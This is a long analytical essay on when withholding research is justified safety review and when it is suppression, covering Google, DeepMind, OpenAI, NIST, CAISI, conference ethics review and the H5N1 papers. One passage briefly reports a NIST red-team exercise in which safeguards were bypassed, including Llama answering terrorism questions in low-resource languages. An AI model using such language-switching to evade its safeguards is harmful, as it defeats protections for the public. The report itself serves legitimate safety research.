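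According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, 2020, and got approval a day later. In November a senior manager told Gebru to retract it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the draft for comment, and that the public relations and policy staff had offered no feedback in two months. Gebru's manager was allowed to read out the objections from a "privileged and confidential" document, but Gebru was not supposed to know who had written them.

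Dean said that Google required two weeks for such reviews and had received the paper a day before the deadline. He also wrote that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set several conditions, including that Google name everyone managers had consulted, and offered to leave if Google refused. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says she was fired.

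Dean's criticism was relevant, since a paper about energy use should discuss ways to reduce it. But the draft had 128 references and mentioned some attempts to make models smaller and to measure their bias, and the conference's reviewers could have asked for more. Some evidence also suggested that Google had applied an unusual standard. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Vice reported that protesting employees used data from internal reviews to dispute the two-week rule. This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from one colleague and a protest letter, but Google had the records needed to settle the question.

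Google's most likely motive was to protect its reputation. The paper contained no trade secrets and nothing that would help an attacker, and it criticized a technology that Google's search engine depended on. Google may also have had a real complaint about how Gebru handled the deadline. The order to retract the paper backfired. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the dispute brought the paper far more attention.

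### DeepMind and commercial secrecy

Five years later, commercial secrecy played a larger part at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead. Publication could be delayed for six months, and Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, says the delay applied to papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" or sensitive. Google had a good commercial reason to restrict publication. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to build GPT.

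A company that openly delays a paper to keep a method from its rivals isn't using safety as a pretext, but the public still loses by the delay. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine a project like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, being released as readily under the new rules.

Other parts of the account are harder to explain by competition. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that DeepMind also held back comparisons that put Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in a bad light. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, which a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have been glad to publish. According to ITdaily, DeepMind withheld that work because it didn't want to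 seem "hostile", which is again a concern about reputation. A safety reviewer might also have delayed a paper on OpenAI's weaknesses, but only until OpenAI had time to fix them.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research and acknowledged that its policy had changed. Most of the scientists who spoke about the change were anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had already described similar problems under his own name in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He wanted scientific papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". This was a long-running grievance, since Carlini was the first author of the paper on memorized training data that Google's lawyers had changed in 2020.

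Carlini was also leaving for Anthropic, a competitor, and chose not to make his specific complaints public. He said that Anthropic shared his views on publishing security research, but admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. A junior researcher may have to accept publication rules that a well-known one can negotiate. One of the Financial Times' sources called being unable to publish "a career killer".

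### OpenAI's research on jobs

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) notes that the story relied on four sources. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham. According to eWeek, he wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

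The reporting structure of Cunningham's team was also a problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says that OpenAI's chief economist, who managed the research, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. Lehane was responsible for OpenAI's standing with governments and the public, which a study predicting heavy job losses could hurt. Under this arrangement, the team published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but readers can't judge what it means for workers as a whole if the team keeps its less welcome results private.

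OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded the team's work since hiring its chief economist, and that the team studied both benefits and possible disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as "an actor in the world" it had to take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon's argument comes close to a safety argument, since alarming forecasts from a leading AI company could affect markets and laws. That is a good reason to explain how uncertain a forecast is, or to publish proposals alongside it, but not to withhold it. Nobody could use a study of unemployment to attack anyone, and governments need such studies to prepare.

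Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report that warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy, had similar trouble at OpenAI, which he left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he described increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish. He said OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything that mattered to him. Such limits could arise without anyone wanting to silence him. If five departments each have a 20% chance of objecting to a paper, and they decide independently, only about a third of papers would draw no objection.

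### Political pressure on safety findings

Governments can suppress research on the dangers of AI. In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run a two-day exercise in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers tried to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the researchers found 139 new ways to do so. For example, Meta's Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also found that some categories in NIST's own guide to AI risks were too vague to use.

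In August 2025 Wired reported that NIST had never published the results. Several people familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected the administration's hostility to diversity programs was the reason. But a former NIST employee said it had also been "very difficult" to publish such studies under President Biden. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

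Safety could have justified withholding the working prompts until the companies had fixed their systems, but not the criticism of NIST's guide or the general finding that safeguards failed in some languages. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies could have started on fixes right away. NIST (2025) published a pilot report from the same testing program in November 2025, apparently on a different exercise, so it hadn't stopped publishing on the subject altogether.

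In 2026 the restrictions became broader. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the pause came as concern grew that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

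The worry about weapons was reasonable, because a detailed report on what a model can do might help a criminal choose which model to use. But officials could have removed the sensitive passages, and they stopped the reports instead. Later that month Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own party, sent a letter asking the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI had not resumed by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center also had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

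Outsiders had few ways to check whether politics had influenced these decisions. In August the Commerce Department deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). The change followed a dispute about the census, not AI, but the policy covers the whole department. That month the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

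A government reviewer can lose its independence to elected officials as well as to companies. In this case the pressure came from politicians rather than the industry, so it was not regulatory capture in the usual sense. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the pause.

### How to tell suppression from editing

Companies have a strong case for keeping much of their research private. They pay for it, it often uses confidential data, and their researchers agree to approval rules when they take the job. The law generally doesn't require companies to publish. If the public treated every unpublished study as a scandal, companies might stop studying the harm their products do. Google's review didn't stop all critical work. Dean said in 2020 that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year.

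People who quit over a dispute may also give a one-sided account. They may have a new employer to please or not accept that their paper was weak. Clark and colleagues make the same point about scientists who wrongly believe they were censored. Coworkers who thought the review was fair have less reason to call a journalist. But not all the evidence comes from people who left. The Financial Times spoke to current DeepMind employees, and Reuters read internal correspondence and compared drafts with published papers.

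Drafts are particularly useful because they show what reviewers changed. Safety is a plausible reason if a reviewer removed a working attack and left the conclusion alone, but not if the reviewer changed the conclusion and left the attack in. Emails can show whether reviewers raised a safety concern before or after they learned the result was embarrassing. Researchers would be more willing to hand over these documents if the law protected whistleblowers.

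A few documents can't show how often this happens. An auditor would have to compare how a company treats favorable and unfavorable papers. If its reviewers block 10% of favorable papers and 30% of unfavorable ones, the auditor would need about 60 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A large laboratory produces enough papers for this, but its unfavorable papers may also be weaker or more dangerous than its favorable ones, which could explain the difference. Clark and colleagues therefore suggest sending journals papers with identical methods and different results. An AI company could test its own reviewers the same way, with two versions of a paper that differ only in whether its model or a rival's performs better.

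Auditors should also look at a company's standards of proof. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that when Meta's researchers reported that Facebook improved well-being, they had accepted results as significant below a threshold of 0.1. A later collaboration with Meta found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform before the 2020 election. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, that result had a value of 0.076, which is below the earlier threshold, but the researchers treated it as not significant. The correction was good statistical practice, and the two studies had different authors and aims, so this isn't proof of bias. But if a company regularly demands stronger evidence of harm than of benefit, its readers will get a distorted picture even if it never blocks a paper.

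## How often would reviewers get it wrong?

If reviewers checked every paper, most of the papers they flagged would be harmless, even if the reviewers were honest and skilled, because dangerous papers are rare. Nobody knows how rare, so the numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose researchers write 100,000 AI papers in a year, and 100 of them are dangerous enough that blocking them would do more good than harm. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They catch 80 dangerous papers and miss 20, but they also flag 4,995 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 papers they flag, or about 1.6%, are dangerous.

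Now suppose the same reviewers look only at 2,000 papers in named categories, such as working attacks on software in use, and that these contain 90 of the dangerous papers.

| | Broad review | Narrow review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous papers caught | 80 | 72 |
| Dangerous papers missed | 20 | 28 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 4,995 | about 96 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 43% |

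The narrow review misses eight more dangerous papers but flags about 4,900 fewer harmless ones. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of categories. If the categories contained only 50 of the dangerous papers, the narrow review would miss 60, and 29% of the papers it flagged would be dangerous.

It would also help to have a second group of equally skilled reviewers independently recheck the 5,075 flags from the broad review. They would uphold the flags on 64 dangerous papers and about 250 harmless ones, so about 20% of the remaining flags would be right. However, the two rounds of review together would miss 36 dangerous papers.

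### When a flag justifies a block

Whether 1.6% is too low depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of a wrongful block, H the harm that a correct block averts, and p the chance that a flagged paper is dangerous. Blocking the paper averts pH of harm on average and costs (1 − p)C. It is worth doing when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + H)

If H is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The narrow review passes easily and the broad review fails. If H is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1% and both pass.

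The broad review catches eight more dangerous papers than the narrow one, with about 612 extra wrongful blocks for each. It is therefore the better of the two only if H is more than about 612 times C. If H is between about 62 and 612 times C, the broad review is better than no review but worse than the narrow one.

Very large values of H lead to strange results. If H is 1,000 times C, blocking all 100,000 papers unread would also pass, narrowly, because it would prevent 100,000C of harm and cause a loss of 99,900C. This calculation wrongly assumes that C stays the same however many papers reviewers block. A field can do without one harmless paper much more easily than without all of them.

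Much of the disagreement about safety review is about H. Suppose two reviewers agree that a paper has a 1% chance of being dangerous. One expects other researchers to publish the same method within weeks, so blocking it would avert little harm, and puts H at 20 times C. The threshold is then 4.8%, so this reviewer would publish. The other thinks the method could help someone start an epidemic and puts H at 500 times C. The threshold is then 0.2%, so this reviewer would block. They already agree on p, so to settle the matter they need evidence from outside the paper about attackers, defenders and how soon others will find the method.

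The rule also assumes that reviewers weigh harm to society, but a reviewer who fears blame may weigh mainly the harm to themselves. And it assumes that reviewers must either block the whole paper or approve all of it. If they can remove one paragraph instead, C is much smaller, and they can reasonably act on a weaker suspicion.

### One group can publish, and one reviewer can refuse

Several groups may make the same discovery, and any of them can publish it. If each of five groups has a 10% chance of releasing a hazard, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when every group is unbiased and wants what is best for everyone, because the group that most underestimates the danger will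 be the one that publishes.

In their model, a release has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each group estimates V with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a group wrongly publishes a harmful result with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N groups does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single group publishes 16% of the time. With five groups, at least one publishes 58% of the time.

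A group can protect against this by asking how good the release would be if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, each of two groups should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a reply to the paper, argues that rational groups largely escape the curse. However, they need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, which is hard when laboratories keep their work secret. Bostrom and his coauthors also suggest that the groups could decide by majority vote.

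The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If four reviewers judge independently, each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless papers, and one objection is enough to block a paper, they will block 18.5% of harmless papers (1 − 0.95⁴). Requiring a second objection reduces this a lot. The figures below also assume that each reviewer catches 80% of dangerous papers.

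| Objections needed to block | Dangerous papers blocked | Harmless papers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 81.9% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 41.0% | 0.0006% |

Real reviewers aren't independent, because they have similar training and read the same guidelines. If all four always made the same mistakes, every row would show 80% and 5%. The true figures probably lie between these and the table's, so a second objection would still help, but less than the table suggests.

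Both versions of the curse can affect AI research at once. A careful company that gives each of its departments a veto will block many of its own useful papers, but it can't stop a less careful company from publishing a dangerous one.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to the majority has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another reply, argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. In AI, a laboratory has good reason to defer to others before releasing a dangerous method, but a researcher has much less reason to defer to colleagues before reporting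 that their employer's product is harmful.

### What conferences have found

Machine learning conferences have the best public records of reviewers looking for harm in thousands of papers. Their ethics reviewers also deal with consent, bias, privacy and copyright, so the records are only a rough guide to how well reviewers would spot dangerous methods.

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Its call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, warned that the conference might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". *AI Ethics Statements* notes that a checklist replaced the impact statements in 2021.

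In the first year, 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes the organizers' account, points out that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria were used, and that enforcing ethics could easily lead to rejecting papers for their conclusions.

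Rejections remained rare as the process grew. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports one rejection in the main track that year. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) gives similar figures for a leading conference on language processing.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
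| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 selected for full ethics review, 4 recommended for rejection |

These numbers don't show that harmful papers are rare. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) says the process is mainly meant to give authors feedback, and reserves rejection for gross violations. Scrutiny was also uneven at ICLR (2023), which gave priority to papers that scored above 4.5 out of 10 in technical review. This saves time, but researchers can still post low-scoring papers online.

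In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so whether a paper was flagged depended mostly on which committee read it. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers, but only because both left most papers unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.11.

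The ethics specialists who assessed the flagged papers agreed less often than the two committees, but their agreement was much further above chance. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that, when two specialists reviewed a paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed in about 26%. That gives a kappa of about 0.49. So the weakest part of the process was deciding which papers the specialists should see. Technical reviewers had flagged some papers because they disliked them or thought the results were poorly presented. They had also missed papers on surveillance and papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organizers found these papers later by searching for keywords.

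The following year was not much better. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. There may have been more, because the organizers checked by hand only the 115 flagged papers for which nobody had named a specific issue. In the datasets track, 50 of 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue, while four had problems severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Over 112 papers in the main track had flags with no explanation. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* also says that a "huge majority" of flags come without an explanation.

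NeurIPS then required reviewers in the main track to name at least one area of concern. They flagged 3.2% of papers in that track, down from 3.5% the year before (NeurIPS, 2023). We can't tell from this whether the flags became more accurate.

Conferences also have far more papers to check than they did in 2020. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that submissions to the main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025 but only 641 ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025). It asked ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, with two weeks for the main round (NeurIPS, 2026). At that rate, 641 reviewers could give about 1,600 papers two reviews each, which would cover 7% of the 2025 submissions.

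AI may add to reviewers' workload. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026.

If each flagged paper gets two reviews and each specialist reviews five papers, the broad review in the invented example would need about 2,030 specialists, and the narrow review about 67. A conference that tried to run the broad review would have to rush its specialists or use less qualified people, and either would probably increase both kinds of error.

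### Averaging reviewers' risk scores

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes a way to combine reviewers' opinions into one number. Reviewers would use a list of risks, each weighted by how bad its consequences could be. They would score the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply each score by the risk's weight, and add up the results. The publisher would average the reviewers' totals. A paper whose average exceeded a set threshold could face rejection, further review by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

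Averaging prevents a single alarmed reviewer from blocking a paper. To set the weights, a publisher also has to say how bad it thinks each harm would be. The weights serve much the same purpose as H, so people would argue about them too, but they could at least do so in public before anyone knew whose paper was at stake.

The arithmetic is less convincing. Suppose the threshold is 25. A paper with ten minor risks, each with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 3, scores 30 and gets extra scrutiny. A paper with one grave risk, with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 2, scores 20 and passes. The publisher could give grave risks much larger weights, but the likelihood scale would still be too coarse. A reviewer might give a likelihood of 1 both to a paper with a 1 in 100 chance of grave harm and to one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If H is 1,000 times C, the publisher should block the first paper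 and publish the second under the blocking rule.

Averaging can also hide expert knowledge. If one biologist gives the grave risk a 5 and three computer scientists give it a 0 because they don't understand the method, the average is 12.5 and the paper passes. When scores differ this widely, a publisher should ask the reviewers to discuss them. The score also leaves out the benefits of publication, so it can't justify a block by itself. It would be more useful for deciding which papers need a closer look.

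The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends that publishers track false positives and adjust the process accordingly. It also suggests a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, so that outsiders can check for bias against any group. It warns that people with a stake in an AI model could use the rules to suppress research that exposes its risks. But publishers would find error rates hard to track. They would seldom find out whether a blocked paper was harmless, and checking a random sample of approved papers would turn up almost no dangerous ones. In the invented example, 1,000 papers approved by the broad review would contain 0.2 dangerous ones on average. A publisher would learn more by slipping test papers with known dangers in among the submissions.

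### Would AI reviewers help?

Researchers have already tested AI reviewers this way, but with planted mistakes instead of dangers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and gave the papers to twelve systems. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one found 81% in machine learning. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. More detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37%. Newer models would probably do better, but a conference would still have to test the exact model and instructions it planned to use.

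For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were clearly false. This is a share of reported problems, not of papers, so it isn't comparable to the 5% in the invented example. An AI reviewer that read all 100,000 papers and caught 80% of the dangerous ones could wrongly flag only about one harmless paper in 1,000 if it were to match the narrow review's 43%.

Combining several AI reviewers finds more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A safety reviewer would need to notice omissions too. For example, one problem at NeurIPS in 2021 was that some authors had attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately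 warning the organizations concerned. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when reviewers' reports are combined.

An AI reviewer's judgement can also depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In an experiment summarized by Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, four models assessed 200 published papers. When the models were told in their instructions that the authors had already revised the manuscript once, the overall acceptance rate rose from 4% to 18%, and one model's rate rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. A company that wanted to suppress criticism could adjust the instructions instead of pressuring a human reviewer, and authors would have no way to notice unless the company published its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that people could learn to exploit a system's known weaknesses, and that review could come to depend on a few AI companies. Those companies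 would then be screening papers about their own products.

Conferences already use software to screen submissions for reasons other than safety. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organizers of its position paper track used a detector to check whether authors had followed its policy on AI-written text. They decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123.

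AI reviewers could help most in choosing which papers the specialists should see, the step where human reviewers did worst. They can read every submission and apply the same narrow categories to each, leaving people to judge the few hundred that remain. A conference could first test them on old papers that are no longer dangerous, such as those describing attacks on software that everyone has since patched, so nobody would have to write a new dangerous paper for the test.

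## What did review achieve in biology, research on people and patents?

Conferences only began checking AI papers for harm in 2020, too recently to show what decades of review do to a field. Biologists, ethics boards and patent offices have held back research for longer. They were usually responding to a real danger, but they also stopped or slowed a lot of work that posed little risk.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

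By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. To find out whether it could spread more easily, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so the results suggested that H5N1 could evolve to cause a pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

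The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and an outside board that advises the government on biosecurity reviewed the papers that autumn. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main finding but omit details that would let someone recreate the viruses. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to pause such experiments for 60 days to give governments time to discuss them. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the experiments didn't resume until a year later.

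Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the details that were to be cut from the papers to recognize a dangerous strain, so someone had to decide who could see them. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals had agreed to the cuts in principle, but only if the US government set up a way to share the details. At the end of March the board was still calling for one. In February, experts meeting at the World Health Organization had favored full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data at that meeting and then revised their papers.

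The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March and received a classified briefing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm soon, because the altered viruses didn't seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help health officials track wild strains and choose vaccines.

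The six who voted against Fouchier's paper thought his altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original. They also disagreed with the majority about the benefits of publication. They doubted that mutations produced in a laboratory would match those in nature, and pointed out that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

New evidence only partly explains the board's reversal. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. That concern was reasonable, but it had no bearing on whether the papers were dangerous. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH afterwards that the organizers had arranged the meeting to produce approval.

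Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology. He argued that the export rules exempted basic research, but applied for a licence and got it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus later challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

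Both papers eventually came out with their methods included. The review made the authors explain more clearly how dangerous the viruses were and why the findings mattered for public health, but it also delayed publication by about half a year. Another study in the same issue of *Science* found that some wild viruses already had two of the mutations, which laboratories monitoring outbreaks would have wanted to know earlier. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper since, which counts somewhat against the six members' fear of near-term misuse.

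The board concluded that reviewers should look for such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. By the time it saw the papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

### From a list of 15 agents to a ban on outcomes

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use biology on the day the board's March meeting began. It has widened the rules several times since.

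| Policy | Research covered | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 named agents and toxins | Funders, and later universities too, review it and manage the risks |
| 2017 | Work expected to produce or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens | Extra review before funding |
| 2024 | Risky experiments with 91 agents and toxins, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Review by the university and the funder |
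| 2026 | Seven outcomes with any biological agent, if serious harm could follow | No federal money |

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for risky projects among those they funded. A second policy required universities to set up their own reviews for the same kinds of research (Federal Register, 2014). The list of 15 agents was easy to apply, since laboratories that worked with none of them could ignore it, but it could not include undiscovered viruses. Under the 2017 policy, reviewers were therefore asked to judge whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic. By 2022, the health department's committee had reviewed only three projects under it.

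The COVID-19 pandemic put pressure on the US government to extend its rules to more pathogen research. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says that the 2024 policy responded partly to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan, China, that had altered bat viruses. The number of listed agents and toxins rose from 15 to 91, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers to comply with such rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky projects.

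Universities spent the next year preparing for the new rules. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules took effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace them. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order covered activities similar to those in earlier policies if they could have "significant societal consequences". Several experts told *Science* that this wording was too vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

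At NIH, managers overruled staff who tried to apply the wording narrowly. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might fall under the order, but had then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones really did. The staff had sorted real problems from false alarms, as the ethics specialists at NeurIPS do, but NIH's deputy director treated this as an error and ordered them to submit the full list for a pause.

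NIH suspended more than 40 grants. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 that dealt with tuberculosis, and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But researchers who test a new antibiotic often grow bacteria that survive it, to learn how resistance develops, and this work can easily fall under a rule against creating resistant germs. Some of these experiments may have deserved a closer look, but it is hard to believe that tuberculosis research made up about half of the most dangerous biology NIH was funding.

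The replacement policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, has no list of agents. It bans federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. The policy defines such harm to include economic damage and information hazards. Projects that might meet these criteria go to a new independent board, which should give its advice within 90 days where practicable.

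Parts of the policy answer complaints about earlier reviews. The government must publish the names of the board's members, who cannot have conflicts of interest, and the board must report on its recommendations every year. In the H5N1 case, NIH both paid for the research and ran the advisory board. Because harmful results can be accidental, the policy also requires researchers to keep checking their work after it has been funded.

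The penalties give scientists and universities a reason to be too cautious, though. A scientist who fails to recognize and report a banned result can lose federal funding for up to five years, and so can the university. The policy sets no penalty for stopping harmless work. The board can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects are not covered. A cautious university will therefore report many harmless projects, and the board will have less time for the dangerous ones.

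Lipsitch was less impressed by this policy. In an excerpt from *Science* published by the Society of Environmental Journalists as *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says that officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant it to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, says the policy is not meant to impede research or its publication. The policy is indeed mild on publication, since it only suggests that journals consider stricter review for borderline papers.

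Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to tell universities how to apply the policy. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no such guidance from NIH. The flagged research remained on hold, more than a year into a pause that NIH had called temporary.

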